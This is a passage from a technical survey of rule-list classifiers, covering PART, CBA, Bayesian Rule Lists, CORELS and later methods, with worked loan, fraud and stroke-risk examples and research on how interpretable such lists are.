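Suppose a learner has found its first rule and considers deleting the rule's only condition. The rule is wrong on 5 of the 35 examples it covers, or 14.3%. Without the condition, it would predict "positive" for everything and be wrong on 14 of 110, or 12.7%. The learner therefore deletes the condition, and the list ends because the rule now covers every example. All three rules together would have made only 11 errors, but the learner pruned the first before it could find the other two.

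Their program, PART, avoids this by growing part of a decision tree for each rule:

1. Choose a test as C4.5 does and split the remaining examples into subsets.
2. Expand the subset with the lowest entropy first, splitting it further in the same way until it ends in leaves.
3. When all the branches below a test are leaves, check whether a single leaf would have an estimated error no higher than theirs. If so, replace them with that leaf and continue with the next subset. If not, stop growing the tree.
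4. Turn the leaf that covers the most examples into a rule, discard the tree, remove the examples the rule covers and start again.

PART makes a rule more general only after it has explored the alternatives below that point in the tree. In the example, it would test the effect of b when a is false before dropping both attributes. It needs only one rule from each tree, so it saves time by leaving the other branches unexplored. Eventually the tree for the remaining examples is a single leaf, whose rule has no conditions and serves as the default.

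Frank and Witten compared four programs on 34 datasets, with ten runs of tenfold cross-validation, counting only differences that were significant at the 1% level:

| Compared with | PART more accurate | PART less accurate |
|---|---|---|
| RIPPER | 14 | 6 |
| C4.5 | 9 | 6 |
| C5.0 | 6 | 10 |

The results support the claim that a list can be accurate without being optimised as a whole, although the evidence is weaker than it looks from the counts. If PART and RIPPER were equally good, a split as uneven as 14 to 6 would occur about 6% of the time. PART's lists were also longer than RIPPER's, so optimisation may still be worthwhile when someone has to read the list. On the breast cancer data, on which several earlier learners had done poorly, PART scored 69.6% and RIPPER 71.8%, compared with 70.3% for always predicting "no recurrence".

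### CBA: mining all the rules, then cutting the list

Liu, Hsu and Ma (1998), in *Integrating Classification and Association Rule Mining*, separated finding rules from arranging them. Their program, CBA, first searches for every rule that meets two thresholds. The rule's confidence, the share of the examples it covers that belong to the predicted class, must be at least 50%. Its support, the share of all training examples that it covers and classifies correctly, must be at least 1%.

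CBA then builds a list:

1. Sort the rules by confidence, and sort those with equal confidence by support.
2. Take the next rule. If it correctly classifies at least one remaining example, add it to the list and remove all the examples it covers.
3. Set the default to the commonest class among the examples that are left, and record the total errors of the rules and this default.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are no rules or no examples left.
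5. Find the first point at which the total was lowest, delete every rule after it, and use the default recorded there.

With the loan rules in their original order, the totals would be as follows. The first row, with no rules, is only for comparison.

| Rules in the list | Errors by rules | Errors by default | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 36 | 36 |
| R1 | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| R1, R2 | 5 | 15 | 20 |
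| R1, R2, R3 | 8 | 8 | 16 |

A program that stopped as soon as a rule failed to reduce the total would stop at R2 and never try R3. CBA completes the list before it cuts, and it can only cut from the end, so it would keep all three rules, including R2, which saves no errors.

CBA would order these rules differently, because it measures confidence on all the applicants who meet a rule's conditions, whatever the rule's position. R1 is right on 18 of 20 (90%), R3 on 13 of 16 (81%) and R2 on 28 of 35 (80%). With R3 second, the totals after each rule are 20, 16 and 16, so CBA cuts R2 and leaves two rules for refusal and a default that grants loans. The confidence printed beside R3 would still be 81%, although R3 is right on only 70% of the applicants it captures after R1.

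Like entropy in CN2, confidence favours narrow rules that happen to make no mistakes. The support threshold excludes the narrowest rules only if the dataset is large. In the lender's records, a rule that covers just one applicant meets the 1% threshold.

Liu and colleagues tested CBA on 26 datasets with tenfold cross-validation. Its average error was between 15.6% and 15.8%, depending on the settings, compared with 16.7% for C4.5rules, and it had a lower error on 16 datasets. The search found about 35,000 rules per dataset on average, even though it hit a memory limit on 16 datasets. Pruning conditions reduced this to about 2,400, and the final lists averaged 69 rules, ranging from 5 to 386.

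Liu and colleagues acknowledge that these lists are generally longer than those of C4.5rules, but argue that the length doesn't matter because the list is only for making predictions. They say people who want to understand the data can look through all the mined rules instead. That may help a biologist looking for patterns, but an applicant who wants to know why a lender refused a loan needs the rule that determined the decision and the rules before it.

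### Three ways to choose the default class

The programs described so far arrange their rules and choose their defaults in these ways:

| Program | Order of the rules | Default class |
|---|---|---|
| CN2 (ordered) | as learned | commonest in all the training data |
| C4.5rules | by class, fewest false positives first | commonest among uncovered examples |
| RIPPER | by class, rarest first | commonest class, fixed in advance |
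| PART | as learned | commonest among uncovered examples |
| CBA | by confidence, then support | commonest among uncovered examples |

CN2 and RIPPER choose the same default class, but in RIPPER the choice also determines which rules it can learn. With two classes, RIPPER's default is normally also the most common class among the examples that no rule covers. If each rule is right on more than half of the training examples it covers, it removes more examples of the rare class than of the common one, so the common class stays in the majority.

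CN2 has no such protection, since its rules can cover most of the examples of the common class. This matters most when the other class is rare and important. Suppose a bank has 1,000 payment records, 50 of them fraudulent, and the rules cover 930 legitimate payments and no fraudulent ones. CN2's default, "legitimate", would miss all 50 frauds. Using the most common class among the uncovered payments, "fraud", as the default would catch all 50 and misclassify only the 20 remaining legitimate payments.

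Such disagreements are less likely when the classes are very unequal. In this example, the rules have to capture more than 900 of the 950 legitimate payments before fraud can be the majority of those left. With 600 legitimate payments and 400 frauds, capturing just over 200 legitimate ones would be enough. But when the choices do differ in unequal data, using the overall majority class as the default can misclassify every case of the rare class.

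Choosing the default class from the uncovered examples has its own weakness, because there may be very few of them. After a long list of rules, a two-to-one majority among three remaining examples could determine the prediction for every future input that matches no rule. If the rules cover the whole training set, no examples remain, and the program needs another way to choose the default.

All three methods also treat every error as equally serious. Suppose the bank's rules have caught 30 frauds, leaving 20 frauds and 945 legitimate payments for the default. Each method would choose "legitimate". If missing a fraud cost the bank 100 times as much as a false alarm, "fraud" would be the cheaper default, because 20 missed frauds would cost as much as 2,000 false alarms and "fraud" would cause only 945. But that default would block nearly every payment, so the bank would do better to look for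 more rules.

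## 2011 to 2026: Searching for the best whole list

Most of the programs described so far choose one rule at a time. Even if each rule is the best available when the program picks it, a different list made from the same rules may be shorter and more accurate.

Suppose a bank has 200 payment records, 60 of them fraudulent, and a default of "legitimate". It can choose from three rules that predict fraud:

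- Rule A covers 40 frauds and 4 legitimate payments.
- Rule B covers 30 frauds and nothing else.
- Rule C covers the other 30 frauds and nothing else.

Half of the frauds that A covers also meet B's conditions, and the other half meet C's. A program that picks the rule removing the most errors at each step starts with A, which removes 36, while B and C would each remove 30. It then has to add both B and C to catch the last 20 frauds, so it ends with three rules and 4 errors, whereas B and C alone would make no errors.

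Deleting A at the end would repair this list, and programs such as RIPPER do revise their rules. But RIPPER's output doesn't show how far its list is from the best one. Rudin and Ertekin point out in *Learning Customized and Optimized Lists of Rules with Mathematical Programming* that when a greedy program returns an inaccurate model, the user can't tell whether short rules are a poor fit for the problem or the program missed a good set of them. From 2011, Cynthia Rudin and several groups of co-authors developed methods that score the list as a whole.

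### Integer programming and the height of the default

Bertsimas, Chang and Rudin (2011), in *Ordered Rules for Classification*, first mine a large set of rules and then order them, as CBA does. They choose the order using integer programming, a technique for maximising a sum subject to linear constraints when some variables must be whole numbers. Given enough time, a solver can prove that no better solution exists.

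Each of the L available rules gets a height, from L at the top of the list to 1 at the bottom. The constraints let only the highest rule that matches a training example decide it. The available rules include two with no conditions, one for each class. Whichever of these is higher becomes the default, and the rules below it never fire. The solver therefore chooses the default class and the order together. It maximises

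(correct predictions − wrong predictions) + R × (height of the default).

The second term favors placing the default higher, which shortens the list. Bertsimas and colleagues set R to 1/L, so even moving the default from the bottom to the top would not be worth one extra error.

The loan list has five available rules in this scheme: R1, R2, R3 and the two rules without conditions. In the original order, the default rule, "grant", is fourth from the top and so has a height of 2. The list is right on 84 applicants and wrong on 16, so it scores 84 − 16 + 2/5 = 68.4. Moving R2 below "grant" raises "grant" to a height of 3 without changing the number of errors. The score rises to 68.6, so the solver would drop R2.

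Rudin and Ertekin use a similar objective, but they count only correct predictions and add a small cost for each condition. Their weight on the default's height, C, has a simple meaning: one rule fewer is worth C correct predictions. They show its effect on 204 patients who had breast cancer surgery, where the task is to predict whether each survived for five years. The lengths in this table include the default:

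| C | Length of list | Patients the default captures | Correct in training | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 divided by the number of rules | 8 | 4 | 163 | 77.5% |
| 1/4 | 6 | 134 | 159 | 75.5% |
| 1 | 4 | 153 | 157 | 73.5% |

The default rule's share of the patients rises from 2% to 75%, and its prediction changes from "died within five years" to "survived". Predicting "survived" for every patient would be right for 152 of the 204, so the three rules above the default in the shortest list add only 5 correct predictions.

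Under the stated objective, the shortest list should not have been chosen. At C = 1, it has four fewer rules than the longest list but makes six fewer correct predictions. The solver probably stopped before it found the best order, which is a weakness of the method. Rudin and Ertekin limited the ordering step to between 2 and 20 hours. Bertsimas and colleagues also generally stopped the solver before it had proved an order optimal, and it took between 6 seconds and 6 hours to reach its final order.

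Bertsimas and colleagues compared their lists with C4.5's trees on 11 datasets. The lists were more accurate on five, less accurate on five and equally accurate on one. They averaged 11.8 rules, including the default, while the trees averaged 14.5 leaves. The method did best on a dataset of 958 finished tic-tac-toe boards, where the task is to predict whether X won. It found one rule for each of the eight winning lines and a default of "no win", and classified every test board correctly. C4.5 averaged 35 leaves and 93% accuracy. CART, another greedy tree program, averaged 21 leaves and 89% accuracy.

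Rudin and Ertekin tried a full range of settings for CART and C5.0 on this problem, and neither program found the pattern. They present this as a case study in the danger of greedy methods, but greedy lists may not fail as these greedy trees did. Every board with three X's in a row is a win, so Rivest's greedy algorithm with three conditions per rule is guaranteed to find a list that fits the training boards, though it may be a longer one.

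### Bayesian Rule Lists

Letham, Rudin and colleagues (2015), in *Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis*, replace the chosen penalty with a prior, a probability for each possible list before the program has seen which class each example belongs to. Their method, Bayesian Rule Lists or BRL, also starts from a mined set of conditions. The prior describes how one might generate a list at random:

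1. Draw the number of rules, m, from a Poisson distribution with mean λ.
2. For each rule, draw the number of conditions from a Poisson distribution with parameter η, leaving out zero and any size that the mined set doesn't contain.
3. Pick one of the unused mined rules of that size, each with equal probability.

The user sets λ and η to the list length and rule size that seem reasonable. The default does not count towards m.

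The prior heavily penalizes extra rules. Suppose λ is 3, η is 1, rules have one or two conditions, and the mined set contains 2,000 two-condition rules. Adding a particular two-condition rule to a list of five rules multiplies the prior probability by 3/6 for the extra length, 1/3 for the rule's size and 1/2,000 for the choice of rule. The product is 1/12,000, so the rule is worth adding only if it makes the training data at least 12,000 times more probable.

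To measure how probable a list makes the data, BRL looks at the examples each rule captures. With two classes and the settings that Letham and colleagues used, a rule that captures a examples of one class and b of the other contributes a factor of

a! × b! / (a + b + 1)!

A rule that captures three examples of the same class contributes 1/4, while one that captures two of one class and one of the other contributes 1/12, so the formula gives higher values to rules that separate the classes. The default contributes a factor calculated in the same way from the examples that no rule captures. Each rule, including the default, predicts a probability instead of a class, using the Laplace estimate from CN2. The default in the loan list would give an applicant a 33/42, or 79%, chance of deserving a loan.

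There are far too many lists to score them all, so BRL takes a random walk through them using a standard method called Metropolis–Hastings. At each step it proposes to move, add or remove one randomly chosen rule. It usually accepts a change that makes the list more probable and sometimes accepts one that makes it less probable, so it can later undo an early mistake such as Rule A. After many steps, the walk visits each list roughly in proportion to its probability.

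The most probable list tends to be too short, because a long list shares its prior probability with many others of the same length. Letham and colleagues therefore calculate the average length and rule size of the lists BRL visited, and return the most probable of the lists close to both averages. BRL can also average the predictions of all the lists it visited, but nobody could then trace a prediction to one rule.

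BRL also classified tic-tac-toe boards perfectly, but Letham and colleagues had set λ to 8 and η to 3. Tic-tac-toe has 8 winning lines of 3 squares each, so the prior contained part of the answer. A better test used artificial data generated from random lists of five rules, chosen from 100. As the number of examples rose from 100 to 5,000, the lists BRL visited came closer to the one that had generated the data.

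### Predicting strokes

The main study concerned atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke. Doctors often estimate this risk with CHADS₂, a score that gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, age 75 or older and diabetes, and two points for a previous stroke or similar event. Letham and colleagues wanted a model that was as easy to use but learned from data.

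They took the insurance records of 12,586 patients on Medicaid, the US health programme for people with low incomes. Each patient had at least a year of records before the diagnosis and a year after it, and 1,786 of them, or 14%, had a stroke in that second year. The possible conditions covered 4,146 drugs and diagnoses, plus age and sex. Mining kept those that held for at least 10% of patients, alone or in pairs, which left about 2,200. With λ at 3 and η at 1, one of the five rounds of cross-validation produced this list:

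| Rule | Stroke risk within a year |
|---|---|
| Paralysis of one side of the body, and over 60 | 58.9% |
| Cerebrovascular disorder | 47.8% |
| Transient ischaemic attack ("mini-stroke") | 23.8% |
| Narrowed or blocked carotid artery, without infarction | 15.8% |
| Altered state of consciousness, and over 60 | 16.0% |
| Aged 70 or under | 4.6% |
| Default | 8.7% |

All five rounds gave lists of length 7, counting the default. That is six rules, twice as many as the prior expected.

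The default here covers a meaningful group, people over 70 with none of the listed histories, because the rule above it captures everyone aged 70 or under. Judging by the widths of the 95% intervals that Letham and colleagues give for each risk, the default decides roughly 4,000 of the 10,000 training patients. About a quarter of all the strokes happened in this group, which the list does not divide any further.

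The researchers compared models by AUC, the probability that a model predicts a higher risk for a random patient who had a stroke than for a random patient who did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

| Model | AUC | Training time in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| BRL, one list | 0.756 | 21 |
| BRL, average of many lists | 0.775 | 21 |
| CHADS₂ | 0.721 | – |
| CHA₂DS₂-VASc, an extended version | 0.677 | – |
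| CART and C5.0 trees | 0.704 | 13 and 3 |
| Logistic regression | 0.767 | 0.05 |
| Random forest | 0.774 | 699 |

The list ranked patients better than CHADS₂ and both greedy trees. The comparison with CHADS₂ favours BRL somewhat, because BRL learned from patients in the same database as the test patients, while CHADS₂ had fixed weights from elsewhere. The trees also learned from this database, so the comparison with them is better evidence that searching over whole lists helps. Logistic regression, which adds up weighted evidence from many factors, did slightly better than the single list and trained in three seconds.

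### Falling rule lists

A doctor might expect the rules in a list to run from the highest-risk patients to the lowest. The stroke list does, except that the fifth rule gives a slightly higher risk than the fourth, and the default gives almost twice the risk of the rule above it.

In Wang and Rudin's falling rule lists, from 2015, no rule may predict a higher risk than the one before it, so the default must have the lowest risk. A reader who wants to find the patients at highest risk can start at the top and stop once the risk is low enough.

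The end of the stroke list is easy to repair. Replacing "aged 70 or under" with "over 70" swaps the last two groups, so the risks become 8.7% for the last condition and 4.6% for the default rule. The other fault is harder to fix. Swapping the fourth and fifth rules moves patients who meet both conditions from one rule to the other, which changes both risks, and the new risks might not fall in order either.

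The requirement also makes the search harder. Rudin and Ertekin warn that the shortcuts they prove for ordinary lists do not hold for falling ones. One shortcut assumes that deleting a rule always leaves a valid list. When a rule is deleted from a falling list, its patients pass to later rules and may raise the risk of one above that of the rule before it, so the list may no longer be falling.

### CORELS and its objective

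CORELS, the program behind the reoffending list in the first section, can find the best list and also prove that it is the best. Angelino and colleagues built it on some of Rudin and Ertekin's shortcuts, but with a search written specially for rule lists instead of a general solver. It minimises

(training errors ÷ number of examples) + λK,

where K is the number of rules above the default. This λ is a penalty, unlike the λ in BRL. With 100 applicants and λ = 0.01, each rule must save more than one error to improve the score. The default adds nothing to K. Rudin and Ertekin do count it in their penalty, but since every list has exactly one default, this adds the same amount to every score and doesn't change which list is best.

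CORELS searches through prefixes. A prefix is the top part of a list, without a default. The search uses a method called branch and bound:

1. Start a queue that contains only the empty prefix.
2. Take a prefix from the queue and calculate a lower bound, a score that no list beginning with this prefix can beat.
3. If the bound is no better than the best score so far, discard the prefix and with it every list that begins that way.
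4. Otherwise, complete the prefix with a default for the most common class among the uncaptured examples. If the resulting list has the best score so far, keep it.
5. Add to the queue every prefix that extends this one by a single rule, and return to step 2 until the queue is empty.

*Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models* (2023), which uses the same search for models that are only partly made of rules, points out that CORELS can take prefixes from the queue in any order. The order affects how long the search takes but, given enough time and memory, not the final score.

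Without step 3, the search would be impractical. *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists* (2022) gives a formula for the largest number of prefixes that CORELS might have to visit. For 100 candidate conditions, two classes, and lists of four rules and a default, that number is 3.2 billion.

### How the bounds cut the search

The simplest bound adds the errors a prefix has already made to the penalty for its rules, and assumes that the rest of the list makes no errors. In Rudin and Ertekin's tic-tac-toe example, each rule adds a penalty of 1/13 of an error, and two bad rules at the top of a list make 26 errors between them. Any list that starts with those two rules therefore scores at least 26.15. Rudin and Ertekin had already found a list that scored 0.69, so they could exclude every list with that beginning.

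CORELS tightens this bound with the errors that no list can avoid, because some applicants have identical records but different correct decisions. The three conditions in the loan example divide the 100 applicants into six groups with identical records:

| Missed payment | High income | Under a year in the job | Should be refused | Should get a loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | 4 | 1 |
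| yes | no | yes | 6 | 0 |
| yes | no | no | 8 | 1 |
| no | yes | no | 3 | 27 |
| no | no | yes | 7 | 3 |
| no | no | no | 8 | 32 |

Adding up the smaller number in each row gives 16 errors that no list built from these conditions can avoid.

This is enough to find the best list by hand. Suppose each rule adds one to a list's score, as each error does. "Grant" alone scores 36. The best one-rule lists score 21 using missed payments, 27 using new jobs and 37 using high incomes. Any list with two or more rules scores at least 16 + 2 = 18. A list that refuses people with missed payments, then refuses people who are new to their jobs, and grants everyone else a loan makes exactly 16 errors, so its score of 18 is the lowest possible.

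Another type of bound sets a minimum number of examples that each rule must capture. Deleting a rule removes its penalty and adds at most one error for each example it captured, so a rule that captures fewer examples than its penalty in errors can't belong to the best list. If the penalty is five errors per rule, for instance, CORELS can ignore every rule that would capture fewer than five applicants.

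CORELS also compares prefixes that capture the same data. "Missed payment, then high income" and "high income, then missed payment" leave the same 50 applicants for later rules. The first order makes 5 errors on the other 50 and the second makes 8. Any later rules would have the same effect in both lists, so CORELS keeps only the first order.

Angelino and colleagues report that, with these bounds, CORELS usually finds the best list within seconds and proves that it is the best within about 10 minutes, on datasets with hundreds of candidate rules and thousands of examples.

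### What the certificate covers

When the queue is empty, CORELS has a certificate of optimality, meaning that no other list has a lower score. This partly answers Rudin and Ertekin's question about what causes a bad result, because if the best list is inaccurate on the training data, a better search won't help.

The certificate applies only to the candidate rules that the user supplied. If the user splits age at 60 and 70, CORELS can't use a split at 65, and if the mined rules have at most two conditions, it can't use a rule with three, even a perfect one. Rudin and Ertekin prove that if each rule is penalized as much as C errors, rules that cover fewer than C examples can be left out, because they can't be in the best list. But the result requires mining all the other rules, however many conditions they have, and there may be too many to search.

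The proof also applies only to the training data. The best list for 100 past applicants may score well partly by chance, and a list with a slightly worse score could do better on the next 100. The penalty discourages rules that capture few people, which reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it.

Finally, "best" depends on the penalty. In the loan data, there are three possible answers:

| Cost of a rule, in errors | Best list | Errors | Rule share |
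|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 4 | refuse missed payments, refuse new jobs, grant the rest | 16 | 30% |
| Between 4 and 16 | refuse missed payments, grant the rest | 20 | 20% |
| More than 16 | grant everyone | 36 | 0% |

CORELS can prove that each of these lists is optimal for its penalty, but it can't determine which penalty is right. R2 appears in none of them because it prevents no errors, so any penalty removes it. R2 explains why 30 people got a loan, but the objective measures only errors and the number of rules.

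A list certified as the best may be only slightly better than the alternatives. When the penalty for each rule equals one error, the original list with R1, R2 and R3 scores 19, one more than the best list. *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists* extends CORELS to find every list whose score is close to the best. A lender could then choose among them by criteria that the objective leaves out, such as whether a list gives a positive reason for more of the lender's decisions.

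### Lists that need no set penalty

RIPPER uses description length to decide when to stop adding rules. In 2020, Hugo Proença and Matthijs van Leeuwen used description length to score whole lists. Their program, CLASSY, adds the bits needed to encode the rules to the bits needed to encode the training classes, and looks for the list with the smallest total. The user therefore doesn't have to decide how many errors a rule is worth.

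The calculation is close to BRL's, since an event with probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits to record. The rule whose prior probability was 1/12,000 would cost 13.6 bits. Using BRL's formula for the examples each rule captures, the classes of the 100 loan applicants take about this many bits:

| List | Bits for the classes |
|---|---|
| Default only | 97 |
| Missed payment, default | 77 |
| Missed payment, new job, default | 69 |
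| Missed payment, new job, high income, default | 71 |

The rule for missed payments saves about 21 bits, so it is worth including even if it takes 13 bits to write down. The rule for new jobs saves only 7, which is enough if there are a handful of candidate conditions and naming one takes two or three bits, but not if there are thousands. The penalty rises with the number of rules the program had to choose from, a correction that CN2's accuracy estimates lacked. R2 makes the description longer even before counting the bits needed to write down the rule.

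The default rule has no conditions to encode, so it adds almost nothing to the length of the list. But the classes of the examples it decides must also be encoded, which takes many bits when those classes are very mixed. Further rules can then save more bits than they add.

CLASSY builds its list greedily rather than searching exhaustively, each time adding the rule that shortens the description most per example covered. It scores whole lists but gives no certificate that the final list is the best, and it could still choose a misleading rule like Rule A.

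### Searching on a sample

An exact search checks a great many lists, and each check takes longer when there are more examples. In 2024, Leonardo Pellegrina and Fabio Vandin introduced SamRuLe, which searches on a random sample of the examples instead. *What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?* (Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez, 2026) reports that the method guarantees how close its list is to the one the full data would give.

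A standard calculation shows why such a guarantee is possible. With 100 candidate conditions, two classes, and lists of three rules and a default, there are 100 × 99 × 98 × 2⁴, or about 15.5 million, lists. For N lists, a sample of

ln(2N/δ) / (2ε²)

examples is enough to estimate every list's error rate to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. For two percentage points and 95% probability, that is about 25,300 examples. The best list on the sample is then at most four points worse than the best list on the full data.

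The size of the full dataset does not appear in the formula, so 25,300 examples are enough whether the bank has a million records or a billion. The result is approximate, however. The default class also comes from the sample, which could matter if few sampled examples reach the default and the classes among them are nearly even.

### Learning thresholds, rules and order together

All the methods that start from mined rules need someone to turn numeric features into conditions first, for example by splitting age at 60. *Neural rule lists*, by Sascha Xu, Nils Walter and Jilles Vreeken (2026), presents NeuRules, a program that learns the thresholds, combinations of conditions and rule order at the same time.

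It does so by gradient descent, the method for training neural networks, which repeatedly makes small changes that reduce the error. Moving a threshold in an ordinary rule from 60 to 60.1 usually changes no predictions, so the error doesn't indicate which direction is better. NeuRules therefore starts with soft versions of rules, in which a person of 59 might meet the condition "over 60" to a degree of 0.4. A small change in the threshold then slightly changes the error. The combinations of conditions and the order of the rules are soft in the same way. During training, the program gradually sharpens everything until each condition is either true or false and an ordinary list remains.

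RL-Net, an earlier neural method, also learns an ordered list, but the rules' positions are fixed in the network. In both programs, the user sets a maximum number of rules in advance.

Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez compared these programs with older ones on 42 public datasets. They tuned the settings of every program and measured macro-F1, which combines how many members of a class a model finds with how often it is right when it predicts that class, and averages the result over the classes. These are the scores of the programs that learn ordered lists:

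| Program | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| CLASSY | 68.6 |
| RIPPER | 66.6 |
| RL-Net | 65.9 |
| CORELS | 65.9 |
| NeuRules | 65.8 |

RIPPER, from 1995, did about as well as programs that search for the whole list at once. This agrees with a remark in the same paper that greedy methods often are optimal or nearly so once someone can compute the optimum. But the comparison is not a clean test of optimal lists. The researchers stopped CORELS after 100,000 steps, which may have been too early to prove a list optimal, and it finished on only 34 of the datasets. For problems with more than two classes, they trained a separate RIPPER or CORELS model for each class. If none or several of these models fired, they picked the most frequent of the candidate classes, so those scores don't come from one list with one default.

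Their own program, FLARE, scored 77.7, but it does not learn a list. Every rule that matches an input adds points for or against each class, in proportion to how well it matches, and FLARE predicts the class with the most points. Each class starts with a score, called its bias. If no rule matches, the biases decide the class, as a default rule would, but unlike a default rule they also count towards every other prediction.

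In one example, FLARE predicts whether a 27-year-old woman earns more than $50,000 a year. The score starts at −1.13, which favours "yes". Not living in a family household adds 1.79, being young adds 1.04, and a postgraduate degree subtracts 0.73. After 35 rules, the total is positive, so the answer is "no". Checking this sum takes more work than finding the first rule that applies in a decision list. The full version of FLARE has about 270 rules, while a smaller version with 33 rules scored 74.0, still well above all the lists.

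A further experiment suggests that part of this gap comes from letting a single rule decide. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez took the rules RL-Net had learned, discarded their order, and weighted them with logistic regression. Macro-F1 rose from 63.5 to 66.6. Some of that gain may have come from the extra weight the regression gave to rare classes, because macro-F1 counts rare classes as much as common ones. The learned rules still mattered a great deal, since random rules of the same size, weighted the same way, scored only 52.5.

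## 2011 to 2026: How much of a list must be read to explain one prediction

Finding the rule that decides a case in a decision list is easier than adding up FLARE's points. But that rule applies only if every earlier rule has failed to match the case, so it is rarely the whole explanation. Clark and Boswell raised this objection in 1991. Later researchers tested how well people understand different kinds of rules and worked out how long a correct explanation has to be.

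### Tests with people

In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011), Huysmans and colleagues asked people with little experience of decision tables, trees and rules to solve problems using them. A decision table is a grid that gives the class for every combination of conditions. Participants were more accurate, faster and more confident with tables than with trees or rules.

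In 2016, Himabindu Lakkaraju, Stephen Bach and Jure Leskovec compared rule sets with Bayesian Rule Lists. Participants answered multiple-choice questions about the models and described the classes in their own words, and they were faster and more accurate with the rule sets. This is evidence against ordered rules, but the sets and lists came from different programs and contained different rules. The program that learned the sets looks for short rules with little overlap, so the order may account for only part of the difference. *No silver bullet* (Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, 2023) adds that this program checks for overlap only on the examples in the dataset, so its rules may still conflict on a new input.

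In 2020, Johannes Fürnkranz, Tomáš Kliegr and Heiko Paulheim tested the common assumption that people find shorter rules more plausible. They collected about 3,000 judgments online and found no strong preference for shorter rules. On some topics, people slightly preferred longer ones.

The size of model people will accept also depends on what they want from it. Otero and Freitas (2016), in *Improving the Interpretability of Classification Rules Discovered by an Ant Colony Algorithm*, mention one project in which users found 41 rules too many to analyse, and another in which a user went through 29,050 rules and picked out 220 interesting ones. *What makes classification trees comprehensible* warns that equating simplicity with comprehensibility can produce models that are neither accurate nor comprehensible.

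The three experiments relied on inexperienced users or online volunteers and workers, so they can't show how well a loan officer or a doctor would understand a list after using it every day. Finding the right prediction is easier than giving a complete reason for it, especially when the prediction comes from the default rule.

### Counting the conditions a reader checks

Otero and Freitas argue that a model's size is a poor guide to its readability because it ignores how the rules produce a prediction. Their alternative, prediction-explanation size, is the average number of conditions a person must check to reach a prediction. In a list, this includes the conditions of the rule that fires and of every rule before it.

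Each rule in the loan list has one condition. The 20 applicants whom R1 captures need one check and the 30 whom R2 captures need two. The other 50 need three, because the default comes after all three rules. The average is

(20 × 1 + 30 × 2 + 50 × 3) / 100 = 2.3.

Otero and Freitas compared nine methods on 32 datasets using tenfold cross-validation. Their own program, cAnt-MinerPB, builds many complete lists by a partly random process, and after each round it makes the choices behind the best list more likely. They also made an unordered version. When its rules clash, it either follows the rule with the highest quality score or adds up the class counts, as CN2 does. The table gives the average number of conditions per prediction, with accuracy in brackets:

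| Method | Breast cancer | Tic-tac-toe | Waveform |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4.5rules | 13.3 (69%) | 33.3 (99%) | 229.1 (78%) |
| PART | 17.0 (69%) | 49.0 (95%) | 151.4 (78%) |
| RIPPER | 3.4 (69%) | 26.9 (98%) | 82.4 (80%) |
| cAnt-MinerPB, ordered | 4.0 (75%) | 8.9 (81%) | 5.6 (75%) |
| Unordered, best rule decides | 2.6 (74%) | 2.4 (92%) | 3.0 (80%) |
| Unordered, counts added up | 8.4 (74%) | 5.2 (80%) | 9.0 (81%) |

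Few readers would check 229 conditions to understand one prediction. But the ordered version of cAnt-MinerPB averaged seven conditions or fewer on 25 of the 32 datasets, and RIPPER did so on 18. Ordered cAnt-MinerPB also ranked ahead of RIPPER, PART and C4.5rules on average for accuracy, so the shorter lists were not generally less accurate. Tic-tac-toe was an exception because its short lists missed much of the pattern in that dataset.

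A very low score can mean that the list explains nothing. On data about patients who had chest surgery, the ten lists RIPPER learned averaged 0.4 conditions per prediction. Any list with a rule above the default requires at least one check for every patient, so at least six of the ten must have contained only the default.

The unordered version that follows the best rule had the lowest score on 29 of the 32 datasets, but the measure is biased towards it. Yang and van Leeuwen argue that ranking rules by quality brings back an order, yet the measure counts the earlier rules in a list but not the higher-ranked rules in a set. Adding up class counts avoids this ranking, but on average it took more conditions per prediction than reading an ordered list.

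*Why Do Tree Ensemble Approximators Not Outperform the Recursive-Rule eXtraction Algorithm?* (2024) uses a similar average, but for the "else" rule of an unordered set it counts the conditions of all the other rules, since they must all fail. In tests on ten datasets, a program called RuleCOSI+ often produced the fewest rules but scored poorly on this measure because it produces decision lists. The paper concludes that trees are better when interpretability matters, since a reader only has to follow one path.

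### What guarantees a prediction

Both measures count the conditions a person reads, which can be far more than the number of facts that justify the prediction. The perfect tic-tac-toe list in the previous section has eight rules with three conditions each, one rule for each line that X could complete. A board that reaches the default, "no win", matches none of them, so its count is 24. But if X has none of the three squares on one diagonal, those three facts prove that X hasn't won, because every row, column and diagonal includes at least one of those squares.

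An abductive explanation formalises this idea. It is a set of feature values that guarantees the prediction whatever the other features are, and from which no value can be dropped. *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists*, by Alexey Ignatiev and Joao Marques-Silva, applies this definition to lists. One prediction may have several abductive explanations of different lengths, as these three loan applicants show:

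| Applicant | Decision | Abductive explanations |
|---|---|---|
| No missed payment, high income, over a year in the job | R2 grants | No missed payment and high income; or no missed payment and over a year in the job |
| No missed payment, ordinary income, over a year in the job | Default grants | No missed payment and over a year in the job |
| Missed payment, ordinary income, under a year in the job | R1 refuses | Missed payment; or ordinary income and under a year in the job |

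The second applicant reaches the default because three conditions have failed, but the explanation includes only two facts. It leaves out the applicant's ordinary income because R2, like the default, grants the loan, so a high income would not have changed the decision. An explanation only has to exclude earlier rules that predict a different class.

For the first applicant, the guarantee doesn't depend on which rule fired, because the default rule would have granted the loan even without the high income. Logic alone can't determine which of the two explanations to give, although the lender would presumably mention the income.

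The third applicant may want to know what would have led to a different decision. A contrastive explanation is a set of features that could change the prediction if their values changed, where no smaller part of the set would be enough. This applicant has two such explanations. One is the missed payment together with the income, and the other is the missed payment together with the time in the job.

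Every abductive explanation includes at least one feature from every contrastive explanation, and it would no longer do so if any of its features were removed. "Missed payment" appears in both contrastive explanations, so it is an abductive explanation by itself. Income and time in the job together form another, because each contrastive explanation includes one of them. The same relationship holds in reverse, so a program that has found all the explanations of one kind can derive those of the other.

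### Why default predictions need long explanations

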